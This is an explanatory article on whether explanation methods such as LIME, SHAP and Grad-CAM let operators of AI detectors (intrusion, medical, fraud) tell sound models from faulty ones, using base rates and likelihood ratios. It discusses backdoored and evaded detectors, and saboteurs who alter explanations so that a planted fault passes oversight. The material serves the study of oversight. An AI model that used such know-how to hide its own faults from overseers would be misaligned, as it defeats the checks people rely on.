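# Can explanations tell operators when to trust an AI detector?

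## Detectors, their operators and the promise of explanations

An AI detector is a model that classifies whether an input contains something of concern, such as a network intrusion, a tumour, a fraudulent payment or a faked photograph. Most detectors pass their verdicts to an operator, the person who decides whether to act on them, such as a security analyst, a radiologist or a fraud investigator. Many detectors are neural networks whose inner workings people cannot read, so developers often add an explanation, meaning any output they offer as the reason for the verdict. It may be a heatmap over an image, a ranking of features, a set of similar past cases or a few sentences of text. Developers also use explanations to debug their models, but the usual argument for showing them to operators is that someone who can see why a detector reached its verdict can better judge whether to trust it.

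### An intrusion detector and its alarms

A network intrusion detector, for example, watches an organisation's traffic and sends alarms to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. It scores each event, such as a burst of connections or a pair of logins, by how closely it resembles an attack, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold the organisation has set. An alarm about a harmless event is a false alarm, and an intrusion that scores below the threshold is a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

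The analyst may have little information about an alarm. One alarm in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) concerned a user who had logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. It listed the successful and failed logins in each city (4 and 1 in Seattle, 11 and 3 in Moscow), an ordinary telecom provider in both, and a 0% likelihood of a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Nobody can travel that far in that time, so a stolen password is a reasonable guess, but other alarms of the same type have harmless causes, such as a mobile device or a cloud server. The analyst has to either escalate the alarm to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

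### Why most alarms are false

Intrusions are rare, and their rarity is enough to make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the numbers for a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each of which touches ten records, so that 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is true:

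P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(A|I) is the detection rate, the share of intrusions that raise an alarm. P(A|not I) is the share of harmless events that raise one. Since P(I) is 0.00002 and P(not I) is 0.99998, even a tiny value of P(A|not I) swamps the rest of the formula. If the records fall into events of ten, there are 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For a detector that catches both, the results are these:

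| Harmless events that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The detection rate matters much less than the false alarm rate. With one false alarm a day, a drop in the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are true only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson doubted that real detectors could keep false alarms that rare and still catch half of all intrusions.

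"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless events that raise an alarm or the share of alarms that are false, and the two can differ greatly. In this example, a detector with 100 false alarms a day is wrong about 0.1% of harmless events and about 98% of its alarms. An event without an alarm has at least a 99.998% probability of being harmless, but that would be true even if the detector never raised an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring than the figure suggests.

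Data from a working SOC show the same imbalance. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-member security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were linked to a successful attack. The alerts came from predefined rules on an unusually open research network, so other organisations' figures will differ.

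The remaining alerts included real attacks that failed (at least 27%) and what analysts call benign triggers (another 49%). In a benign trigger, the rule correctly matches an event that the organisation has a good reason to allow, such as the use of an outdated version of Java that a legacy system still needs. Even if an explanation of such an alert is accurate, the analyst should still dismiss the alert, because the deciding fact lies outside the detector. The network alerts also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

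The effect on analysts is harder to measure. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, 52 volunteers recruited at a university sorted simulated alarms. The false alarm rate was 50% for one group and 86% for the other, and the volunteers were not told the rate. Both groups escalated most of the true alarms. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of escalated alarms that were true) was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group.

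The lower base rate, rather than worse judgement, can account for nearly all of the drop in precision. Both groups sorted about three quarters of their alarms correctly. A rough calculation from the averages of the 50% group suggests that equally skilled people would reach a precision of about 31% on the harder queue, because only 7 of its 50 alarms were true.

Analysts cope with this load by using blanket rules to suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and depending heavily on the severity scores that tools assign, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). The researchers still count the base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

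### What an explanation adds to an alarm

Suppose the detector flags a port scan, in which an attacker tries one network port after another to find a way in. An attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the verdict, and here it might rank the number of connections first and their short duration second. An explanation by similar examples shows the analyst earlier events that the model treats as alike. A counterfactual describes a small change to the event that would have reversed the verdict, such as fewer connections. A concept explanation uses familiar categories, such as "scanning" or "password guessing". A text explanation gives the reasons in sentences, and language models now write many of these.

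Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for people to read directly. For most others, a separate procedure produces an explanation after the verdict. That explanation may be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what drove the verdict, or merely plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. An analyst who reads "many short connections" beside a port scan alarm cannot tell from those words alone whether the explanation is faithful.

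### Four ways a detector can be untrustworthy

Ordinary error is the most familiar kind of failure. A traveller's VPN sets off an alarm, or an intrusion happens to resemble a nightly backup and scores too low to raise one. An analyst who investigates the false alarm finds no intrusion, but a miss produces no alarm to investigate. Testers can estimate how often these errors happen if they have labelled data that resemble the traffic the detector will process.

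A shortcut is harder to catch. It is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to what the detector should find. If every attack in the training data came from the same few laboratory machines, a model could score very well by recognising their addresses while learning almost nothing about attacks. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, warn that such a model appears to perform well but cannot generalise. More test data from the same laboratory would not expose the shortcut, because it works there too. The analyst would see an excellent record and alarms that are often correct until attackers used other machines.

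Attackers can also mislead a detector that nobody has tampered with, by crafting an input that exploits an unintended weakness left by training. Security researchers call this evasion. Attackers usually use it to make an intrusion pass for harmless traffic, so the analyst sees ordinary traffic and no alarm.

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has put in the detector on purpose. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The detector works properly on all other inputs, so its good test results are genuine but don't show what it does when the trigger is present. If the backdoor makes the detector pass an intrusion as harmless, the analyst again sees no alarm.

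Analysts in a SOC read explanations of alarms, but evasion and this type of backdoor both result in no alarm. Nobody will read explanations for the nearly 100,000 events a day in Axelsson's example that raised no alarm. An explanation could help only if someone looked for missed attacks, for instance by checking a sample of the events that the detector had passed, or if the fault also visibly changed the explanations of other alarms. A radiologist who reads every scan alongside the detector's verdict is better off, since a negative verdict can come with an explanation too.

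### Trust and reliance

The terms for describing how operators use detectors come largely from research on older automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for the analyst means accepting or rejecting the detector's output.

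Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. An analyst can distrust a detector and still escalate most of its alarms, because a missed intrusion would be worse than a wasted hour. One volunteer in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* reported doing something similar, escalating many more alarms than seemed to deserve it to avoid missing a threat. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures reliance poorly compared with a record of operators' decisions.

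A detector's trustworthiness is how well it does its job under the conditions it will meet in use, which for an intrusion detector include people trying to defeat it. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley had already named the corresponding behaviours in 1997, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. They found that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

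Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, it has contributed to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Reliable automation can make the problem worse. Lee and See describe experiments with highly reliable automation in which people who had several other tasks often missed its faults, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them.

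The analyst needs discrimination, the ability to treat sound and faulty outputs differently rather than accept more or fewer of both. Calibration, Lee and See's term for matching trust to a detector's overall quality, isn't enough for this. If 2% of alarms are true, a perfectly calibrated analyst gives every alarm a 2% chance of being true and is no closer to finding the two intrusions among the 102 alarms. Lee and See's related idea of "resolution" describes how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

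### The promise

Lee and See traced trust in automation to information about its performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mainly give information about process. Lee and See recommended that designers reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and that they aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. But in research they reviewed, more realistic images led people to trust and rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and pilots became more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A vivid heatmap might well increase operators' trust and reliance in the same way, whether or not it is accurate.

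The best-known version of this idea is the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched in 2017. In a presentation to industry, DARPA (2025) states the programme's aim as helping users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. For detectors, this implies a claim that experiments can test, namely that operators who see the reasons for a verdict can tell whether the detector is working properly or is faulty or manipulated. This requires that the explanation show what drove the verdict, that the fault be visible in the explanation, and that the operator notice the fault and act on it. Trust formed this way would be warranted, meaning that the detector's trustworthiness caused it.

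Security researchers have adopted this idea more often than they have tested it. Nadeem and colleagues report that their field adopted explanations to increase practitioners' trust, which is a different goal from helping them trust a model only when they should. They read more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies, of which 58% offered explanations to help a model's users make decisions. Only 14% of cases included a user study.

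In *SoK*, another survey of the field, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) hope that explanations will protect analysts from "blind faith" in a model and help developers find features that should not matter. For a port scan, they regard the detector's decision as trustworthy if the explanation highlights many connections, their short duration and the low rate of successful logins, because these fit both the attack and what the analyst knows about it. This is a sensible check on a single verdict if the explanation is faithful. But a detector with a backdoor could pass it on every port scan that lacked the trigger.

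## What an explanation must show to justify trust

"Many short connections" looks like a sensible explanation for a port scan alarm, but a faulty detector could produce the same explanation. It should reassure the analyst only to the extent that faulty detectors produce it less often than sound ones. If both produce it equally often, the analyst learns nothing from it about whether the detector is sound.

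Security researchers use explanations mainly to increase trust, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on users' trust, finds the same aim in many other studies. It also reports that discussions of the benefits of explanations often neglect their use for recognising wrong predictions.

### Trust that depends on the detector

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of warranted trust, which is trust caused by the model's trustworthiness. Making the model better or worse must therefore be able to change that trust. The paper gives the example of a polished interface. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so people who trust models with good interfaces will often be right. But their trust would stay the same if the model deteriorated behind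 the same interface, so it is unwarranted even when the model is good.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust needs a "contract", a statement of what the person expects the model to do. An analyst could reasonably trust an intrusion detector to recognise ordinary port scans without trusting it to withstand an attacker who has studied it. An explanation might support the first expectation but be irrelevant to the second.

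Their definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change the model's real quality (for instance, by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of that trust is warranted. To attribute the change to an explanation, they would also need a group without explanations, because people may notice a damaged detector from its mistakes alone.

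Explanations can affect trust even when they have no connection to the model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also received explanations, which ChatGPT wrote to justify each suggestion using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of the participants with explanations followed the suggestions, and they were more critical of the AI's performance, yet they reported more trust in it. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the trust result is tentative. But any trust these explanations added was unwarranted, and a questionnaire alone would have made them look successful.

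### How much a reassuring explanation is worth

Whether trust is warranted is a yes-or-no question in this definition, but evidence comes in degrees. Bayes' theorem, which gave the share of true alarms in Axelsson's example, also shows how much an explanation should change someone's confidence in a detector. With S for a sound detector, F for a faulty one and R for a reassuring explanation:

odds of S after seeing R = odds of S before × P(R|S) / P(R|F)

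The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often sound and faulty detectors produce a reassuring explanation.

Suppose an organisation is 95% confident that its detector is sound, or odds of 19 to 1. If 90% of sound detectors and 80% of faulty ones would produce a reassuring explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Seeing such an explanation raises the odds to about 21 to 1 and the confidence to about 95.5%. If only 10% of faulty detectors would produce such an explanation, the ratio is 9. The odds then rise to 171 to 1 and the confidence to about 99.4%.

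This table applies the same calculation to 1,000 imaginary detectors, of which 950 are sound and 50 are faulty. In every row, 855 of the sound detectors produce a reassuring explanation and the other 95 produce a troubling one.

| Faulty detectors with a reassuring explanation | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a reassuring explanation | Confidence after a troubling explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
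| 45 of 50 (90%) | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 1.125 | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 | 99.4% | 68% |

A reassuring explanation is useful only to the extent that faulty detectors fail to produce one. Making the explanations of sound detectors more convincing would achieve little. If all 950 sound detectors produced a reassuring explanation, but 80% of faulty detectors still did, confidence that a detector with such an explanation is sound would rise only to 96%.

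The last column shows that a troubling explanation does not prove a fault. Even in the bottom row, a detector with a troubling explanation is more likely to be sound than faulty, because faulty detectors are rare. Sound detectors can also produce odd explanations for good reasons. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, gives the example of suppressor variables, features that have no statistical relation to what the model predicts but that the model needs for its best performance. For example, total network traffic might be no higher during attacks than at other times, yet still help determine whether 500 connections are unusual. An analyst who saw total traffic at the top of an attribution might wrongly suspect a shortcut.

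Analysts read many explanations, and weak evidence can add up if the explanations are independent. Ten independent, reassuring explanations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the confidence from 95% to about 98%. But explanations are rarely independent. A detector whose fault appears only on certain inputs can produce ordinary explanations for all the others, so after the first ordinary explanation, the next nine add very little.

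These percentages are all invented, and an organisation cannot learn the real ones from its own detector's explanations. Researchers can estimate them with planted faults, which are shortcuts or backdoors they deliberately put into models so that they know which models are faulty.

### When someone controls what the operator sees

The calculation assumes that nobody selected the explanation the operator sees. An explanation that a supplier picks for a demonstration is much weaker evidence. A faulty detector might produce a reassuring explanation for only 10% of its alarms, but a supplier with 20 alarms to choose from has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the alarms are independent). The supplier of a sound detector will almost certainly find one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 1.1, and with 50 alarms to choose from it is almost exactly 1. This can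 happen without dishonesty, because anyone who writes a manual will tend to pick the clearest example.

Someone who can alter explanations can make every detector look sound, which makes the ratio exactly 1. This matters most for deliberate faults, because a person who plants a backdoor has a motive to tamper with the explanations too. Suppose that saboteurs caused the faults in 10 of the 50 faulty detectors and made sure that their explanations are reassuring, while only 4 of the 40 detectors with accidental faults produce reassuring explanations. Of the 869 detectors with reassuring explanations, 855 are sound, so overall confidence rises from 95% to 98.4% because most of the accidental faults have been ruled out. But all ten sabotaged detectors are still among the 869, so a reassuring explanation is no evidence against sabotage, and the probability of sabotage rises slightly, from 1% to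 1.2%.

### More acceptance or better discrimination

Even an explanation with a high likelihood ratio is useless if the operator overlooks or misreads it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, sets out three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. The likelihood ratio describes only the cues, so measuring what operators do with them requires another tool.

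In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which models decisions based on uncertain evidence, to study how people detect errors in AI outputs. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. Langer and colleagues also apply it to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

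Let H be the share of faulty outputs that the operator rejects, and F the share of sound outputs that the operator rejects needlessly. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the operator rejects sound and faulty outputs at the same rate. A separate measure, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, captures response bias, and here it is higher for operators who are more reluctant to reject any output.

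An operator who rejects 60% of faulty outputs and 40% of sound ones has a d′ of about 0.5, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.40) is −0.25. If the operator rejects only 40% of faulty outputs and 22% of sound ones with explanation A in the table, d′ is still about 0.5, since z(0.22) is −0.77, but c rises from 0 to 0.5. The operator accepts more outputs of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart. With explanation B, the operator still rejects 60% of faulty outputs but only 22% of sound ones, which doubles d′.

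| | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | Correct decisions if 10% of outputs are faulty | Correct decisions if 50% of outputs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation A | 40% | 22% | 0.5 | 74% | 59% |
| Explanation B | 60% | 22% | 1.0 | 76% | 69% |

When few outputs are faulty, A and B lead to almost the same share of correct decisions. A does this well only because most outputs should be accepted, and an operator who accepted everything would be correct even more often, 90% of the time. But the share of faulty outputs that get through has risen from 40% to 60%. If half of the outputs in an experiment were faulty, A's apparent benefit would disappear.

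Greater acceptance can still be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that people who are less accurate than an AI can do better by taking more of its advice, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad. If the aim is only to get people to rely more on a good detector, explanation A succeeds. But it gives them no extra protection if the detector is bad, and it would do harm if the detector got worse without anyone noticing.

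Measuring d′ requires testing people on both sound and faulty outputs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, warns that researchers still surprisingly often test people on only one of the two kinds of item they are supposed to distinguish. An experiment that tests only whether an explanation raises trust in a working detector has this flaw, because people who trusted every detector would give the same result. The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two normal distributions with the same spread. It gives no finite value if someone rejects all or none of the outputs of either kind, which can easily happen in a study with few faulty ones. Wixted describes standard corrections for this problem and, for many practical purposes, recommends the area under the ROC curve, which requires fewer assumptions.

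Researchers have begun to apply these measures to explanations. In a word-puzzle experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI's recommendations made people readier to say that a theme was present, most of all when the recommendations came with an explanation. The type of assistance had no significant effect on d′, which in this study measured how well people solved the puzzle, not how well they recognised bad advice. Berger and colleagues measured how well people recognised bad advice, using data from earlier studies, and found no clear overall improvement when the AI explained its advice.

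### What exactly the operator trusts

An operator may trust a single output, the model that produced it, the method that produced the explanation, or the supplier of the whole system. Evidence that supports trusting one of these may give no reason to trust another.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on certain kinds of cases, people can trust its outputs on those cases while distrusting the model in general. Conversely, a detector may be very accurate overall and still send an analyst mostly false alarms, as Axelsson showed using base rates.

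Deciding whether to trust a detector in general and deciding whether to trust one of its outputs call for different explanations. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare medical AI with laboratory tests. Doctors know which biochemical reactions a test relies on, but nobody can explain an individual patient's result. For an AI system, a ranking of the features that matter across all patients gives a similar general understanding, while an attribution for one patient offers an explanation of an individual result, which laboratory tests lack. A general ranking might expose a shortcut that the model uses all the time, but a shortcut that affects only a handful of patients would barely show up in it.

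In either case the operator also has to trust the explanation method. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes criteria for the robustness of explanations and of the methods that produce them. Existing studies show that failing these criteria undermines trustworthiness, but the paper leaves it to future experiments to test whether meeting them correlates with correct explanations. Operators often have only their own sense of what looks right. If an analyst trusts the method because its explanations look sensible, and then trusts the detector because of those explanations, neither judgement has independent support.

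Trust in a supplier is trust between people or organisations. A hospital that buys a detector may rely on an outside expert who has examined it. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a legitimate source of trust in the model, but no property of the model can show whether the expert, or the supplier, deserves to be believed. If one company provides both the detector and its explanations, a reassuring explanation cannot show that the company is honest.

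### Is accuracy enough?

People may trust a doctor because she gives good reasons for her diagnoses or because her diagnoses have usually been right. Jacovi and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI. "Intrinsic" trust requires that people understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. "Extrinsic" trust comes from the model's record, so it is in effect trust in the tests that produced the record. In medicine, researchers and ethicists disagree about whether a good record is enough.

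Amann and colleagues argue that thorough testing is not enough to justify trust, because even a thoroughly tested system makes errors. Some are random and come from noise in the data, while others are systematic and affect patients who differ from those in the training data. They expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors. If a clinician disagrees with the system's output, an explanation may reveal that the system relied on something medically irrelevant. Random errors are harder to identify, and will probably go unnoticed if the clinician agrees with the output.

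Their main example is a model that identified high-risk patients very well from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital but much less well elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used only for high-risk intensive care patients. Testing at other hospitals was enough to reveal the problem. But an explanation could have revealed it earlier, when data from only one hospital existed, and shown the developers what to fix. The explanation would have had to make the cause clear, though, and a radiologist may not recognise the traces that a particular machine leaves in an X-ray.

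Those who consider a good record sufficient point out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was wrong. If an accurate detector that nobody can explain saves more patients than a simpler one that doctors can understand, insisting on the simpler one would lead to avoidable deaths.

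Amann and colleagues reply that medicine's reliance on unexplained treatments does not justify omitting explanations where they are possible. A stronger reply is that an accurate track record can still mislead. Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. More hospital records would only have confirmed the prediction, yet a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have put asthmatic patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing can answer that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that using it for a different decision without a trial would have been the mistake. That is fair,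 but someone had to notice the asthma pattern to know that a trial was necessary.

Detectors that face attackers pose a further problem. A detector with a backdoor does as well as a sound one on test data without the trigger, so a good result has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Jacovi and colleagues accept a test as a basis for trust only if its cases resemble those the model will meet in use, but attackers, whom drugs don't face, look for the cases that testers left out. Still, other people can check what a test covered, repeat it with new data and measure the error rate. By contrast, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticizes explanation methods for lacking theoretical and empirical evidence that their results are correct.

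### False hope or useful leads

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decisions concern individual patients. These three benefits are the usual case for explanations in healthcare. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that existing methods also serve developers and auditors poorly.

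The objection applies to current methods. It doesn't rule out models simple enough to read directly, which need no approximate explanation. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits such doubts about reliability and still defends the need for explanations. Perhaps the best reply is that a method with a poor likelihood ratio overall may have a good one for a particular fault. A heatmap that reveals nothing about most backdoors could still reliably expose a detector that relies on the hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray. An organisation could use it to check for that fault alone, if someone had first tested it on models known to have the fault.

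The critics also see a use for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, concludes that people should use explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. An explanation used this way only has to suggest what to test. If an attribution for an intrusion alarm ranks the source address first, a developer can replay the same traffic from another address. If the score drops sharply, the detector depends on the address, and this finding holds whether or not the attribution was faithful. If the score stays the same, the developer has lost only the time spent checking.

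The share of leads worth following depends on the likelihood ratio. In the example of 1,000 detectors, the better explanations (with a ratio of 9) raise suspicion about 140 detectors, of which 45 are faulty, or about one in three. The poorer explanations (with a ratio of 1.125) raise suspicion about 105, of which only 10 are faulty. Checking all 105 may still be worthwhile if each check takes an hour and a fault could kill people. But the poorer explanations give no lead on the other 40 faulty detectors, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has little reason to call a detector sound.

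Checks like these also need time and access to the model, which an analyst with a queue of alarms rarely has. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or overrides individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch for problems across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. Leads are mainly useful for systemic oversight. The analyst can report a strange explanation to the developers, but still has to decide what to do about the alarm.

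## How explanations are computed and where they depart from the detector

A neural network contains no list of reasons for its outputs, so each explanation method performs a particular calculation on the network. Operators who don't know which calculation produced an explanation can easily misread it. The table lists six common methods. A gradient is the rate at which the detector's score changes when an input changes slightly, and activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next.

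| Method | What it needs from the detector | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores for altered copies of the input | A weight for each of a few features |
| SHAP | Scores for inputs with some features replaced | Each feature's share of the score |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients on a path from a reference input | Each feature's share of the score |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients in a late layer of an image network | A coarse heatmap |
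| TCAV | Activations and gradients in a chosen layer | How often a named concept raises the score |
| Similar examples | Internal representations of the input and of past cases | The closest past cases |

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats the detector as a black box. It comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input. For an intrusion alarm, it works like this:

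1. Make thousands of altered copies of the event, for instance with fewer connections or a longer duration.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original event.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of features, and report its coefficients.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

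Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f(z) is the detector's score for the copy z, and z′ is a simplified description of the copy, such as which words a text still contains. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original event x grows, and σ controls how fast.

LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

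But the coefficients describe the detector only as well as the linear model fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model may fit well, and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports experiments in which the median fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was only about 0.54 and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. The choice of features also limits what LIME can explain. For images, it only greys out random combinations of patches, so it cannot explain a model that recognises old photographs by their overall sepia tone.

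### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies them to models, with the features as players and the rise in the score as the payoff.

Suppose the intrusion detector raises an alarm about an event with many failed logins and an unusual port. Its scores for the four possible combinations are these:

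| | Ordinary port | Unusual port |
|---|---|---|
| Few failed logins | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Many failed logins | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The score rises by 0.8 in total, from 0.1 to 0.9. How much of the rise belongs to each feature depends on which one comes first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

| Order | Rise from failed logins | Rise from unusual port |
|---|---|---|
| Logins first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
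| Port first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The shares of 0.55 and 0.25 sum to 0.8. For a set N of n features, where v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, the share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j, and the second is how much adding j to S raises the score.

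The number of combinations to score grows from four with two features to about 550 billion with 39. A version called KernelSHAP therefore scores only a sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear model to them, much as LIME does. Another version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to avoid listing the combinations, but its running time still varies widely between detectors. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed it on 5,000 network events. It took 1.5 seconds for one tree-based detector and 701 seconds for another, although both had classified the events in under 0.03 seconds.

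The computation that explanations require matters most to anyone looking for missed attacks. Explaining only the events a detector flagged covered none of the attacks it missed. To cover about 95% of those missed attacks, Tolay had to explain 77% to 85% of all events in a test set that was half attacks.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

When the detector is a neural network, a developer with access to its internals can calculate the gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ for every feature at once. For an image, a heatmap of the gradients shows which pixels would affect the score most if changed slightly.

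The gradient can miss an important feature. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 for each failed login up to eight, then stays at 0.8. For an event with 20 failed logins, one more or one fewer would not change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though the failed logins account for the entire score.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline x̄, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and adding up the gradients along a straight line from there to the actual input:

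IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

With a baseline of zero failed logins, the gradient is 0.1 for the first 40% of the way and zero for the rest, so the attribution is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8, the full score.

The experiments below use several related methods. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the explanations of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives cleaner-looking heatmaps.

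### Heatmaps, concepts and similar examples

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process images through layers of small filters. Each filter k in a late layer produces a map Aₖ of where in the image it responds. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score y over that map to get a weight αₖ, then adds the maps together:

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

The Grad-CAM heatmap has the resolution of the late layer, often 7 by 7 cells, and the software stretches it over the whole image. It may show that a detector responded to the upper left of an X-ray, but it cannot separate a small nodule from the rib beside it. Grad-CAM is also of little use for most intrusion detectors because, as Bhusal and colleagues point out, security applications typically use other kinds of network.

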